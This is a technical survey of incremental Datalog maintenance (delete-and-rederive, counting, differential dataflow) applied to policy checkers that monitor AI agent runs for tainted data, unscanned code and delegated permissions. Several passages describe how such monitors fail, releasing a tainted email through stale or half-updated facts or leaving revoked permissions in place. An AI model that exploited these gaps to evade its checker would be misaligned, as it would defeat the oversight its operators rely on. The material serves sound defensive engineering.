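Depends has a conditional lower bound even when the record is append-only. *From Incremental Transitive Cover to Strongly Polynomial Maximum Flow* (2025) encodes the OMv matrix as edges between two layers of nodes and each vector as edges into a new node in a third layer. A path from the first layer to the new node then indicates a 1 in the product. Each vector has its own node, so no deletions are necessary. Similarly, each new event in an agent run arrives with its own incoming edges. If the OMv conjecture holds, the total time for updates and queries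 can't be substantially less than n × m in the worst case, for n nodes and m edges. The 166 million firings for Depends in the 1,000-event model are of that order. Tainted avoids the bound because it only tracks whether some untrusted event reaches each node, so it needs at most one recursive firing per edge.

### Engines that use the method

Nearly all Datalog engines use semi-naive evaluation within a single run of the rules. *Scaling Worst-Case Optimal Datalog to GPUs* (2026) reports that modern engines use it exclusively and describes Soufflé as the long-standing standard on CPUs. Soufflé compiles a set of rules into a C++ program. *XLOG* (2026) runs semi-naive evaluation on GPUs. It creates one delta rule for each recursive condition, combines their results, and removes facts it already has.

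In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe how FORGE streams changes to the event graph into its Soufflé evaluator during the run, so it doesn't have to transfer the whole record at each request. Streaming these base facts does not by itself preserve derived facts between checks.

Google's Mangle engine also uses semi-naive evaluation, according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev. Its main function takes a program and a store of facts, and adds the conclusions to the store. A caller can limit how many facts the function creates, but the documentation lists no argument for marking which facts have arrived since the last call.

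*Cache the Knowledge, Not Just the Prompt* (2026) describes an engine for language-model agents that keeps its conclusions across updates. It also stores rules as data, so adding a rule is just another insertion. In one example, adding a rule for a new question produced 17 answers and left the stored ancestor relation unchanged. An operator could add a prohibition halfway through a run in the same way, without re-evaluating the other rules. However, the engine doesn't accept rules containing "not", so it couldn't run the policy that refuses a payment when no approval exists.

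Invariant Labs' *Invariant Agent Stack* includes an analyzer with a policy language inspired partly by Datalog. The analyzer's monitoring function takes past events and pending events as separate arguments, which correspond to old and arrived in the procedure above. In the documented agent loop, the program passes the full message history at every call. It checks the model's response before any tool runs, and can check again when the tools return results.

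### Negation, aggregates and replaced facts

Within a single evaluation, stratified negation causes no difficulty, because engines such as *FlowLog* (2025) finish each level before they start the next. Between checks, however, a completed level can grow again. Consider this rule:

```
Allow(a) :- ExternalSend(a), not Tainted(a).
```

Suppose the checker finds no taint on an email and stores Allow for it. While the email waits in an outbox, a scanner labels one of its sources as untrusted. The delta rules correctly add Tainted for the email, but they can't remove Allow, so a later check that relies on the stored fact would release the email. The approval rule for payments fails more safely, because a stale Deny only blocks a payment that a supervisor has since approved.

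There is a simple solution if "not" appears only in the rules that produce the verdict. The checker can maintain Tainted, HasSecret and Approved incrementally, then evaluate Allow and Deny afresh for each candidate action without storing the result. These last rules aren't recursive, so they add only a few firings. The solution no longer works if a stored relation itself depends on "not", as in a policy that lets a human review stop the spread of taint:

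```
Tainted(y) :- Tainted(x), Edge(x, y), not Reviewed(y).
```

If somebody reviews v4 after v5 and v6 have inherited its taint, the checker has to withdraw Tainted(v4) and then the conclusions that depended on it, except those with another valid derivation.

Aggregates such as counts and sums have a similar problem. When an agent sends its tenth email, the fact that it has sent exactly nine becomes false. A policy that refuses further emails after ten can avoid this by using the fact "at least ten emails", which stays true in an append-only record. A limit on net spending can't use this approach, because a refund lowers the total. Even without deletions, the theoretical guarantees are weaker when facts carry values. *The Role of Semirings in Incremental View Maintenance* (2026) proves that, for a certain class of such values, acyclic queries without self-joins allow amortized constant time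 per insert if they meet a further structural condition. The proof that this condition is necessary assumes the OMv conjecture and a conjecture about hypercliques. Abboud and colleagues report that faster algorithms for detecting hypercliques have since appeared, so the proof of necessity may need to be re-examined.

Facts about the outside world often replace earlier ones. For example, suppose an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. A $40 payment reduces the balance to $20. If the checker adds the new balance but keeps the old one, a rule that requires a sufficient balance still matches the $60 and permits a second $40 payment. The policy author could timestamp every balance, so that the checker never has to delete one. But the rule would then have to select the latest balance by checking that no later one exists, which requires negation.

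## Withdrawing conclusions by delete-and-rederive and counting

During a run, a checker has to withdraw replaced account balances and other facts about the present moment when they stop being true. Policies use these facts along with the event graph, which never shrinks because each step only adds an event and its incoming edges.

The policy language of Palumbo and colleagues, for instance, has a base fact Current(c), where c is the message from which the agent is now acting. Every step replaces it. Rules use it to determine what the agent has seen so far:

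```
InContext(x) :- Current(c), Depends(c, x).
```

In the 1,000-event model, where every event depends on all earlier ones, moving from event 999 to event 1,000 replaces a single base fact. Each of the 998 existing InContext facts then loses its derivation through event 999 and gains one through event 1,000. The relation grows by only one fact, but an incremental checker needs 1,997 rule firings to update it, while deriving it afresh takes 999. The policy author can avoid this by writing Depends(a, x) for the candidate action a, because a new candidate adds its own facts without changing the old ones.

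The same language has base facts for the caller's identity and roles. If several agents share a checker, the old identity fact disappears whenever a different agent makes a request. Base facts also disappear when an administrator takes away a role, a supervisor revokes an approval, a time window expires, or a refused candidate leaves the record. If a rule contains "not", adding a base fact can also make a derived fact disappear.

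### The scan-before-push rules

Palumbo and colleagues give an example of this last kind for Copilot Chat, a coding assistant in the VS Code editor. The agent can edit files and "push" its changes, which publishes them to a remote repository. The policy refuses a push until a static analyzer, a tool that looks for security flaws in source code without running it, has passed every recent edit. In simplified form, the rules are:

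```
Covered(e)   :- Edit(e), PassedScan(s), Depends(s, e).
Unscanned(e) :- Edit(e), not Covered(e).
Deny(a)      :- Push(a), Unscanned(e).
```

The Depends condition makes a scan count only for edits in its own history, so the agent can't satisfy the policy by scanning first and editing afterwards. The published version also requires the scan to be in the current event's history, and has similar rules for leaked passwords and vulnerable software packages.

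In the scenario, a user asks for a search function in a small web service. The agent writes one that inserts the search text directly into a database command, which would let an attacker run their own commands. The unit tests pass because none includes such an attack.

| Event | What happens | Unscanned edits afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | the agent adds the faulty search function | e1 |
| p1 | the agent tries to push, and the checker refuses | e1 |
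| s1 | a scan finds the flaw and fails | e1 |
| e2 | the agent repairs the function | e1, e2 |
| s2 | a second scan passes | none |
| p2 | the agent tries again, and the Deny rule no longer matches | none |

At s2, PassedScan(s2) arrives and no base fact disappears. The checker derives Covered(e1) and Covered(e2), so the condition "not Covered(e)" fails for both edits and the checker must withdraw Unscanned(e1) and Unscanned(e2). If the first push were still waiting for a verdict, it would also have to withdraw Deny(p1), which was derived from those labels. A checker that only added facts would keep both labels and refuse every later push in the session, however many scans the agent ran.

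A second set of rules stops the agent from accumulating a large amount of unscanned code:

```
Total(t)  :- t = sum n : { Unscanned(e), Lines(e, n) }.
Overdue() :- Total(t), t > 1000.
Deny(a)   :- EditCall(a), Overdue().
```

Suppose three edits change 400, 350 and 300 lines. The total rises from 400 to 750 and then to 1,050, and each new total replaces the one before. At 1,050 the checker refuses a fourth edit. When a passing scan covers all three edits, the total falls to zero, and the checker withdraws Overdue and any denial that depended on it. A sum is easy to update because the checker can subtract the size of each covered edit. If the rule used the largest unscanned edit instead, the checker would have to search for the next largest whenever a scan covered that edit.

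The published rules can leave the agent stuck. If a scan finds a flaw while Overdue holds, the agent has to edit the code to fix it, but the checker blocks all edits until a scan passes. The policy author would have to add an exception, for example for edits that follow a failed scan.

### Delete-and-rederive

*Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) presented two methods for updating stored conclusions when base facts change. The more general one, delete-and-rederive (DRed), works for any stratified rules, including recursive ones. It deletes every conclusion that the change might affect, then puts back those that still have a derivation.

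*Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (Hu, Motik and Horrocks, 2018) describes the method in three phases. The checker completes all three phases for one level of the rules before moving to the next.

1. *Over-deletion.* The checker deletes every fact with at least one derivation that used a retracted fact, then every fact derived from those, and so on, even if some of them have other derivations.
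2. *One-step rederivation.* For each deleted fact, the checker tests whether it is a base fact that still holds or whether some rule can derive it in one step from the facts that remain.
3. *Insertion.* The checker puts those facts back, adds any new base facts, and derives the consequences by semi-naive evaluation.

Stephenson shows that the first two phases can themselves take the form of rules, which an ordinary engine can run. For taint, with a minus sign for over-deleted facts and a plus sign for restored ones, they are:

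```
−Tainted(x) :- −Untrusted(x).
−Tainted(y) :- −Tainted(x), Edge(x, y).
−Tainted(y) :- Tainted(x), −Edge(x, y).

+Tainted(x) :- −Tainted(x), Untrusted(x).
+Tainted(y) :- −Tainted(y), Tainted(x), Edge(x, y).
```

The first three rules read the facts as they stood before the retraction. The last two read only the facts that survived it.

Suppose that in the seven-event run the user pasted text from a web page into the request, v1, so that v1 is untrusted as well as the vendor's file, v3. All events from v1 to v6 are then tainted, and Tainted(v3) has two derivations, one from Untrusted(v3) and one through the edge from v2. If a reviewer clears the vendor's file, the checker retracts Untrusted(v3), but the taint labels should not change because v3 is still tainted through v2.

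| Phase | What the checker does | Tainted events afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Over-deletion | deletes Tainted(v3), then Tainted(v4), Tainted(v5) and Tainted(v6) | v1, v2 |
| One-step rederivation | tests the four deleted facts and restores Tainted(v3), which follows from Tainted(v2) | v1, v2, v3 |
| Insertion | derives Tainted(v4), Tainted(v5) and Tainted(v6) again | v1 to v6 |

The second phase restores only one fact because Tainted(v4) depends on Tainted(v3), which is still missing when the checker runs the test. The whole update takes eight firings: four to delete, one to restore and three to derive the rest. The checker ends with the same labels it started with, and deriving all six from scratch would have taken six firings.

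The disadvantage is similar on a larger scale. If the first two events in the 1,000-event model are untrusted and a reviewer clears the second, the checker deletes 999 taint facts and derives them all again. This takes about 998,000 firings, while a full re-evaluation of the taint rules takes 499,501.

Working level by level limits how far over-deletions spread. In the small example, the checker restores all four facts it deleted before it reaches Deny, which is one level above Tainted, so Deny(v6) stays in place throughout. The checker follows the same order in the scan rules, where adding Covered(e1) at level 1 makes it over-delete Unscanned(e1) at level 2. It finds no other derivation of Unscanned(e1), so it passes the deletion on to the sum at level 3.

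The stored facts are wrong while an update is in progress. After the over-deletion phase, v6 appears untainted, and a checker that evaluated the Deny rule at that moment would release the email. The checker must finish the update before it gives a verdict or prepare the update on a separate copy of the facts.

### Counting derivations

In the other method of Gupta and colleagues, the checker stores how many rule firings currently produce each derived fact, but not which firings they are. When a firing stops holding, the checker subtracts one from the count, and it deletes the fact only if the count reaches zero.

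In the example with two untrusted events, Tainted(v3) has a count of two, and the other five taint facts each have a count of one. Retracting Untrusted(v3) lowers the count of Tainted(v3) to one. The fact still holds, so nothing that depends on it changes, and the update ends after one decrement. v6 never appears clean. In the 1,000-event version, one decrement replaces the 998,000 firings of delete-and-rederive.

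Counting also works for rules that contain "not". When s2 arrives in the coding example, Covered(e1) cancels the only firing that supports Unscanned(e1), whose count drops from one to zero. For rules without recursion, Hu and colleagues call the method optimal in the sense that it examines only the firings that the change starts or stops.

For the counts to be correct, the engine must find each firing exactly once. The careful form of semi-naive evaluation ensures this by distinguishing old facts from new ones. Stephenson's simpler delta rules find some matches twice, which is harmless when the engine only collects facts but would inflate the counts. An Approved fact with an inflated count could remain after its last real derivation is gone, and the checker would then release a payment that nobody had approved.

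Counting also requires a checker to look at all 999 edges into a new event. If it only had to decide whether the event is tainted, it could stop at the first edge from a tainted event.

### Facts that support each other

The weakness of counting appears when conclusions form a cycle. Suppose an operator lets agents pass on the right to send email:

```
MaySend(x) :- Granted(x).
MaySend(y) :- MaySend(x), Delegates(x, y).
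```

The operator grants a planning agent the right to send email. The planner delegates it to a writing agent, and the writer delegates it back. MaySend(planner) has a count of two, one from the grant and one from the writer's delegation. MaySend(writer) has a count of one. The operator then revokes the grant, which lowers the planner's count to one, and the update stops. Both agents keep the right, each because the other has it, although the grant no longer exists.

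Delete-and-rederive gives the correct result because it deletes both facts before it looks for other derivations, and then finds none. It deletes so much at first because a fact left in place could be used to rederive a fact it depends on.

Event graphs avoid the problem because their edges run only forward in time. An event's taint can depend only on its own label and on the taint of earlier events, so it cannot depend on itself. If the counts for all earlier events' taint facts are correct, the next event's count is correct too, and by induction so is every count in the run. The same argument covers the general-purpose relation Depends, since each recursive firing extends a path by one edge and no path returns to its start.

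Hu and colleagues treat counting as a method for nonrecursive rules only. The taint rule and the delegation rule have the same form, so an engine can't determine from the rules alone whether the data will contain a cycle. A checker that uses counting for recursive rules should therefore reject any edge that leads to an earlier event.

Relations between agents, users or files have no such order. Palumbo and colleagues note that Binder, an earlier authorization language based on Datalog, supports delegation. They also describe a deployment on OpenClaw, a personal assistant framework, in which four agents handle a person's private messages, manager, project team and clients. The personal agent and the projects agent may query each other.

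FORGE records these exchanges as events, so its graph has no cycle. But a policy that labelled whole agents, for example as possibly knowing medical details, would create one. If the original reason for the label disappeared, counting would leave both agents labelled, and the checker would block actions it should allow. This stale restriction is inconvenient but less serious than the stale permission in the delegation example, which is a security hole.

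### Searching for another derivation first

Delete-and-rederive wastes the most work when facts have many alternative derivations. Motik, Nenov and colleagues proposed the Backward/Forward algorithm for such cases in *Incremental Update of Datalog Materialisation* (2015). Before deleting a fact, the algorithm searches for a derivation that still leads back to the base facts.

The backward part starts from the fact in doubt. The search succeeds if a remaining base fact or a nonrecursive rule supports that fact. Otherwise, the algorithm checks the conditions of each recursive firing that could produce the fact in the same way, checking each fact at most once. The forward part works out which other facts under examination follow from those the search has proved.

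When the reviewer clears v3, the algorithm checks whether Tainted(v3) has another derivation. It goes back through Tainted(v2) to Tainted(v1), which the label Untrusted(v1) still supports. It then works forward and proves Tainted(v2) and Tainted(v3). It deletes nothing and never examines the labels on v4, v5 and v6.

The algorithm can handle cycles. In the delegation example, the search goes from the planner to the writer and back to the planner, which it is already checking. Neither fact leads back to a grant, so the algorithm deletes both.

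Whether Backward/Forward does less work than delete-and-rederive depends on where the change occurs. Take a chain of 1,000 events in which each depends directly only on the one before, and the first event is untrusted. If a reviewer clears a second label on event 2, delete-and-rederive removes and restores 999 facts, while Backward/Forward checks two. If the second label is on event 999, delete-and-rederive removes and restores two facts, while Backward/Forward checks 999 to get back to the first event. Counting needs one decrement in either case.

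### Delete-and-rederive with counters

Both delete-and-rederive and Backward/Forward run rules backwards. They start from a conclusion and search for facts that would satisfy the rule's conditions. Hu and colleagues found that this can take far more work than running the same rule forwards. One of their examples translates into a rule about files that an agent opened in the same session:

```
Together(f, g) :- Opened(s, f), Opened(s, g).
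```

Suppose that in each of 1,000 sessions an agent opened the company handbook and one other file, different each time. Running the rule forwards takes 4,000 firings. The checker then retracts the 1,000 facts about the other files. To test whether the handbook and a particular file still belong together, it may start with the 1,000 sessions where the agent opened the handbook, and reject them all. Repeating this for each file means checking a million candidates. Reversing the order of the conditions doesn't help, because the rule also derives each pair in the opposite order, and the tests for those reversed pairs would then start with the handbook.

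Rules that contain arithmetic can be just as awkward. For example, a rule may add a payment to an earlier total to produce a new total. Running the rule backwards means starting from the new total and finding two numbers that add up to it.

To avoid these searches, Hu and colleagues combined delete-and-rederive with counting. Their algorithm keeps two counts for each fact. The first includes the fact's derivations from nonrecursive rules and its presence among the base facts. The second includes its derivations from recursive rules. For taint, an event's own Untrusted label adds to the first count, and each edge from a tainted event adds to the second.

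During over-deletion, the checker lowers the counts and stops at any fact whose first count is above zero, because that fact has non-circular support. It ignores the second count during this phase because the support it measures might be circular. Once over-deletion is complete, every firing that might have been circular has been subtracted, so a deleted fact whose second count is still above zero must have a derivation from surviving facts. The checker restores that fact without any backward search. Insertion then proceeds as before and raises the counts again.

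On the seven-event run with v1 and v3 untrusted, this saves only the backward tests. The first count of Tainted(v3) drops to zero, and the later events have no labels of their own, so the checker still deletes all four facts. If v5 also had an Untrusted label, over-deletion would stop there and remove only Tainted(v3) and Tainted(v4). In the delegation example, the checker deletes both facts, both second counts fall to zero, and neither fact returns.

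Hu and colleagues also added the first count to Backward/Forward, which then needs backward searches only for recursive rules. They proved that the counter version of delete-and-rederive updates the facts and counts correctly. They also state, without a separate proof, that it never makes more inferences than the original.

### Measured times for small deletions

Hu and colleagues compared the four algorithms on datasets with 3 million to 289 million base facts. UOBM is a synthetic benchmark. Reactome, Uniprot and ChemBL contain biological and chemical data, and Claros describes archaeological artefacts. SSPE is also synthetic. It contains a random acyclic graph with 100,000 nodes and a million edges, and its rules compute the lengths of paths from one source. Rule sets marked R tend to be highly recursive. The table shows the time in seconds to delete 1,000 randomly chosen facts, averaged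 over ten such deletions.

| Dataset | Base facts (millions) | Delete-and-rederive | With counters | Backward/Forward | With counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UOBM-U | 254.8 | 1,185.87 | 179.24 | 31.96 | 1.18 |
| UOBM-R | 254.8 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Reactome-U | 12.5 | 1.03 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Reactome-R | 12.5 | 62.46 | 26.57 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Uniprot-R | 123.1 | 8.71 | 4.31 | 4.36 | 4.13 |
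| ChemBL-R | 289.2 | 12.22 | 7.91 | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| Claros-LE | 18.8 | 1,741.66 | 1,143.55 | 653.04 | 560.61 |
| SSPE | 3.0 | 1,684.97 | 10.53 | 252.97 | 247.00 |

Counters made delete-and-rederive faster on every dataset. The largest gain was on SSPE, where the average time fell from 28 minutes to under 11 seconds because the algorithm no longer had to run an addition backwards. The counters slowed the initial derivation of all facts by at most about 7%.

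Backward/Forward with a counter was the fastest or nearly the fastest everywhere except on SSPE. On UOBM-U it took about a second, while delete-and-rederive with counters took three minutes. Backward/Forward was faster there because it searched early for alternative derivations, which prevented most of the over-deletion. In the original paper, Motik and colleagues had also found Backward/Forward several orders of magnitude faster than delete-and-rederive on some inputs and never significantly slower.

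All four algorithms were slow on Claros, and their times varied greatly depending on which facts were deleted. With counters, delete-and-rederive took a third of a second in the best case and 95 minutes in the worst. The cause is a relation between places that is both symmetric and transitive. If A relates to B and B to C, then each of the three relates to the other two, so the facts form large groups whose members all support one another. Deleting one fact can make the algorithm delete and rebuild the whole group.

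A policy that treats agents as equivalent when they share a workspace would behave the same way. A group of 100 agents has 10,000 equivalence facts but a million rule firings. *Modular Materialisation of Datalog Programs* (Hu, Motik and Horrocks, 2019) handles such relations with a separate algorithm that finds the connected groups first and then lists their pairs, which takes about n² steps for n members instead of n³. Such an algorithm skips many rule firings, so an engine that uses it can't keep a general count of recursive derivations.

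These times are a poor guide to how long an update would take in an agent run, whose record is thousands of times smaller, but the relative results are more useful. Of the eight datasets, SSPE is the most like an event graph, since it is acyclic and its conclusions spread from a source along the edges. On SSPE, delete-and-rederive with counters was clearly the best of the four methods. On an acyclic graph, a checker could also use plain counting, which Hu and colleagues did not test on recursive rules.

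### When most conclusions change

All these methods assume that a small change to the base facts changes few conclusions, which Gupta and Mumick call the "heuristic of inertia" in *Materialized Views*. This assumption holds for most additions to an agent run, because a new event affects only conclusions about itself. It can fail when a fact near the start of the run is retracted, since almost every conclusion may depend on that fact.

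Suppose the first event in the 1,000-event model is the only untrusted one, and a reviewer clears it. All 1,000 taint facts must then be withdrawn. Delete-and-rederive follows every edge to find them, which takes 499,501 firings, and then tests 1,000 facts and restores none. Counting has to subtract along the same edges. A full re-evaluation of the taint rules takes no firings, because no untrusted event remains. Stephenson makes the same point with the extreme case in which every base fact disappears. Recomputation then takes no work, while delete-and-rederive still has to remove the conclusions one by one.

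Stephenson suggests that recomputation may take significantly less work once a change removes more than about a tenth of the base facts. Measurements by Hu and colleagues show that this threshold varies between datasets. For each dataset, they looked for the largest deletion that one of their two counter-based algorithms could handle in roughly the time it takes to derive everything again. The times below are in seconds.

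| Dataset | Share of base facts deleted | Delete-and-rederive | With counters | Full recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UOBM-U | 50% | 3,660 | 1,540 | 1,560 |
| UOBM-R | 36% | 5,750 | 3,280 | 4,140 |
| Reactome-U | 68% | 6,320 | 30.70 | 30.90 |
| Reactome-R | 31% | 1,780 | 1,070 | 910 |
| Uniprot-R | 47% | 3,470 | 1,570 | 1,980 |
| ChemBL-R | 69% | 7,220 | 4,740 | 2,560 |
| Claros-LE | 8% | 17,810 | 5,010 | 3,360 |
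| SSPE | 2% | 7,240 | 74.36 | 68.28 |

The break-even point ranges from 2% to 69%. It is low on SSPE because deleting 2% of the base facts removes about half of the conclusions. The original delete-and-rederive was slower than recomputation on all eight datasets, by a factor of 1.4 to about 200. It was probably slower on SSPE even for the small deletions. It took 28 minutes to remove 1,000 facts there, while recomputing everything after the larger deletion took just over a minute, though that deletion left fewer conclusions to derive.

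The number of retracted facts is therefore a poor guide to how much work an update takes. A checker may retract only one label at a time, but the work depends on how many conclusions rely on that label, which is usually known only during the update. The checker can limit wasted work by counting rule firings as it goes. If an update has already taken as many firings as the last full evaluation, the checker can abandon it and derive everything from the base facts. This keeps the total to roughly twice the work of a full evaluation, as long as the record has changed little since the last one.

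Recomputation can also be partial. *ZodiacEdge* (Xu and Curé, 2023) handles changes to the rules themselves. Its engine groups together rules that depend on one another recursively. When a rule changes, the engine re-evaluates the group containing it instead of tracing individual facts. On some tests this was up to three orders of magnitude faster than recomputing everything. When a label is cleared, a checker could similarly discard all the Tainted facts and derive them again, but keep HasSecret, Approved and the much larger relation Depends, none of which uses taint.

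## Differential dataflow

Delete-and-rederive needs one procedure for added facts and another for retracted ones, and counting fails when facts support each other in a cycle. Differential dataflow avoids both problems by treating every change as an addition or a subtraction and recording the round of the loop in which each derived fact appeared. *Differential dataflow* (McSherry, Murray and colleagues, 2013) introduced the model and a prototype called Naiad. According to *Differential Dataflow*, a blog post about the paper, Naiad could track groups of connected users in a day's Twitter messages with less than a second's delay as new tweets arrived.

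### Relations as signed differences

The engine stores a relation as a list of changes. Each entry consists of a fact, a time and a difference, where +1 adds one copy of the fact and −1 removes one. The contents of relation A at time t are the sum of all differences up to that time:

```
A[t] = sum of δA[s] over all s ≤ t
```

If a supervisor approves pay1 at step 3 and withdraws the approval at step 8, the list contains +1 at step 3 and −1 at step 8. The entries up to step 5 sum to 1, so the approval holds at that step. From step 8 onwards the sum is 0, so the approval no longer holds.

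A policy becomes a network of operators, such as filters and joins, each of which computes one relation from others. When its input A changes, an operator has to emit the difference that makes its output B correct:

```
δB[t] = Op(A[t]) − sum of δB[s] over all s < t
```

The first term is the correct output at time t, and the second is what the operator has emitted for earlier times. Applying this formula to a whole relation would amount to full re-evaluation. McSherry, Isaacs and colleagues (2012), in *Composable Incremental and Iterative Data-Parallel Computation with Naiad*, explain that the engine only has to apply it to the keys that changed. For the taint rule the key is an event, so an edge into v6 makes the engine apply the formula only to v6.

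Several operators have shortcuts. A filter can process each difference without any history. For a join, let A and B be the facts already processed, and a and b the changes to them:

```
new matches = (A ⋈ b) + (a ⋈ B) + (a ⋈ b)
```

This covers the same combinations as the two-part formula for semi-naive evaluation, but it also works for retractions because the join multiplies the counts of the facts it matches. A fact with difference −1 that matches a fact with count 1 produces −1. If both facts in a match disappear at once, the three terms give −1, −1 and +1, which sum to −1, so the engine removes the match once.

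A fact with several derivations gets a count above 1. An operator called "distinct" reduces every positive count to 1 before the fact goes back into the loop. As in the counting method, it outputs −1 only when a fact loses its last derivation. Without this operator, the count of Tainted for the last event in the 1,000-event model would be 2^998, the number of paths to it from the first event, and counts on a cycle would grow forever.

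### Why a loop needs two-part timestamps

Suppose a single counter numbers the successive versions of Tainted. As the engine evaluates the seven-event run up to v5, Tainted goes through three versions: {v3}, then {v3, v4}, then {v3, v4, v5}. When v6 arrives, the engine could continue in two ways, and each has a serious flaw.

The engine could restart the loop at round 1, where only v3 is tainted. The previous version also contained v4 and v5, so the engine would have to subtract them and add them back before adding v6, which makes five differences for one new fact. On a chain of 1,000 events whose first event is untrusted, adding the last event would take 1,997 differences.

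Alternatively, the engine could start from the last version. Semi-naive evaluation does this, and it works when facts are added but can fail when they are removed. In the delegation example, both agents would keep the right to send email after the operator revokes the grant, as they do under counting.

Differential dataflow therefore gives each difference a time with two parts, the input step and the loop round. One time comes before another only if neither part is larger:

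```
(s1, r1) ≤ (s2, r2)   if   s1 ≤ s2  and  r1 ≤ r2
```

This is a partial order because some pairs of times have no order at all. Neither (0, 2) nor (1, 1) comes before the other, for example. When the engine starts round 1 of step 1, it builds on round 1 of step 0 and ignores that step's later rounds, so it has nothing to subtract. If versions outside the grid count as empty, the difference at any point is:

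```
δT[s, r] = T[s, r] − T[s−1, r] − T[s, r−1] + T[s−1, r−1]
```

The last term adds back what the two middle terms both subtract. A formal account of the model, co-written by Plotkin, treats such differences systematically using Möbius inversion, a technique from combinatorics.

A fact receives a round number when it enters the loop, and each pass raises that number by one. When two facts join, the result takes the larger of their steps and the larger of their rounds. When facts leave the loop, the engine drops the round number and adds up the differences from all rounds of the same step. A nested loop adds a third part to the time.

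### The arrival of v6 and the clearing of v3

In the table, the engine first loads the record up to v5, then receives v6, and later receives notice that a reviewer has cleared the vendor's file, v3. Each cell shows the differences to Tainted.

| Input step | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: record up to v5 | +v3 | +v4 | +v5 | |
| 1: v6 arrives | | | | +v6 |
| 2: reviewer clears v3 | −v3 | −v4 | −v5 | −v6 |

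At step 1, Edge(v5, v6) enters the loop at time (1, 1) and matches Tainted(v5), which has time (0, 3). The match produces Tainted(v6) at time (1, 3), the larger value of each part, and the next pass through the loop advances the time to (1, 4). This is the only new taint difference. The engine does no work on v3, v4 or v5.

At step 2, Untrusted(v3) receives −1, which removes Tainted(v3) in round 1. That subtraction matches the edge to v4 and removes Tainted(v4) in round 2, and the removals continue down the chain. The update takes four rule firings. If the verdict on v6 is still pending, the update also removes Deny(v6).

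If v1 is also untrusted, clearing v3 should not change any labels. The engine still subtracts v3 in round 1, v4 in round 2, v5 in round 3 and v6 in round 4. It adds each fact back two rounds later, because v3 is now tainted through v2 and first appears in round 3. The eight differences cancel when they leave the loop, so the Deny rule receives no change.

The round numbers also solve the problem of circular support, because a fact can depend only on facts from the round before. In the delegation example, MaySend(planner) holds in round 1 because of the grant, and MaySend(writer) follows in round 2. The planner's second derivation, through the writer, belongs to round 3. Revoking the grant removes the planner's right in round 1, the writer's in round 2, and the planner's second derivation in round 3.

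The disadvantage is that the engine also records a difference when a fact merely appears in a different round. Suppose that, in the chain of 1,000 events, a scanner labels the second event untrusted as well as the first. Every event from the second on was already tainted, but each now becomes tainted one round earlier. The engine records 1,998 differences that cancel out. A semi-naive engine would stop after one firing, because Tainted already holds for the second event.

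The next table compares the number of rule firings with that of the earlier methods. The first event is always untrusted. "Dense" means every event depends on all earlier ones, and "chain" means each event depends directly only on the one before.

| Change in a 1,000-event run | Delete-and-rederive | Counting | Differential dataflow | Full re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense: last event arrives | 999 | 999 | 999 | 499,501 |
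| Dense: reviewer clears a second label, on event 2 | about 998,000 | 1 | 1,997 | 499,501 |
| Dense: reviewer clears the only label | 499,501 | 499,501 | 499,501 | 0 |
| Chain: reviewer clears a second label, on event 2 | 1,998 | 1 | 1,997 | 1,000 |

The second row shows differential dataflow's largest advantage over delete-and-rederive. When event 2 loses its own label, the engine lowers the counts of the 998 events after it. Event 1 still taints all of them directly in the same round, so the subtraction spreads no further. On the chain, the advantage disappears because no event after event 2 has a direct edge from event 1.

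### Shared indexes and compaction

To match a new difference against older ones, the engine needs an index of the relation's differences, sorted by key. This index is called an arrangement, and several operators can read it. The taint and secrecy rules both look up edges by their source event, so they can share one arrangement of Edge. In *Shared Arrangements*, McSherry, Lattuada and colleagues tested sharing with four kinds of query on a changing graph of 10 million nodes and 64 million edges. Memory use was about 10 GB with sharing and 40 GB without.

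An arrangement is also useful for goal-directed evaluation. A question such as NeedDeny(v6) becomes an ordinary base fact, and the engine answers it using indexes it already maintains. On a random graph, McSherry and colleagues report a median of 18 milliseconds to find everything reachable from a given node, compared with 9.45 seconds to compute all reachable pairs. For a different query, on a grid, goal-directed evaluation was slower, with a median of 1.08 seconds compared with 0.60 seconds for full evaluation.

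New differences arrive in batches that never change once written. The engine merges old batches a little at a time as new ones come in, so no update has to wait for a large merge. Merging also allows compaction, which combines differences whose times no longer matter. Once no operator needs to distinguish steps 0, 1 and 2 of the example, +v3 from step 0 and −v3 from step 2 cancel, and the engine can delete both. The differences for the other three taint facts cancel in the same way. The engine still has to keep the round numbers of facts that survive, because later updates depend on them.

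Compaction works well for facts that replace one another, such as an account balance or the message an agent is acting on. It can't shrink an event graph, because the graph's nodes and edges all remain true. McSherry (2020), in *Managing memory with differential dataflow*, warns that even clever compaction won't save a system that takes in unlimited data. Compaction also discards history, so an investigator who wants to know which facts the checker held at step 1 has to evaluate the rules again on a saved record.

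### Knowing when an answer is final

The operators run asynchronously, so results for one step can arrive at different times. After the checker submits v6, the output does not contain Deny(v6) until the taint has propagated along the chain. If the checker read the output before then, it would release the email.

The engine prevents this mistake by reporting a frontier, a set of times such that every future difference must have a time greater than or equal to at least one of them. Inside the taint loop, the frontier might be {(1, 3), (2, 1)}. Step 1 can still change in round 3 or later, and step 2 can change in any round, but Tainted at time (1, 2) is final. The frontier needs both times because neither comes before the other.

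Outside the loop, a timestamp contains only the step number. The checker declares that it will submit no more facts for step 1, then waits until the frontier at the output has moved to step 2. If Deny(v6) is still absent, no rule denies the email. In Naiad, the program waited by calling Sync. In the current library, it can monitor an output by attaching a probe.

The checker also needs this signal before it permits an action. The engine evaluates "not" by subtraction, so a rule that allows an email unless it is tainted may first produce Allow(v6) with +1 and then −1 for the same step. The verdict is the sum of these changes after the frontier has passed that step. The signal covers only the facts that the checker has submitted, so a scanner's report that arrives at step 2 can still change the answer for later checks.

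### Differential Datalog

Writing the operators, loops and indexes by hand is laborious. *Differential Datalog*, by Ryzhyk and Budiu, describes DDlog, a compiler from VMware Research that generates them from Datalog rules. The programmer writes rules as if for a single evaluation, and DDlog compiles them into a Rust program that receives insertions and deletions and returns the resulting changes to the derived relations. DDlog accepts stratified negation, including inside recursive rules. One of its introductory examples, which finds paths through a graph while excluding certain nodes, has the same form as the rule that stops taint at reviewed events.

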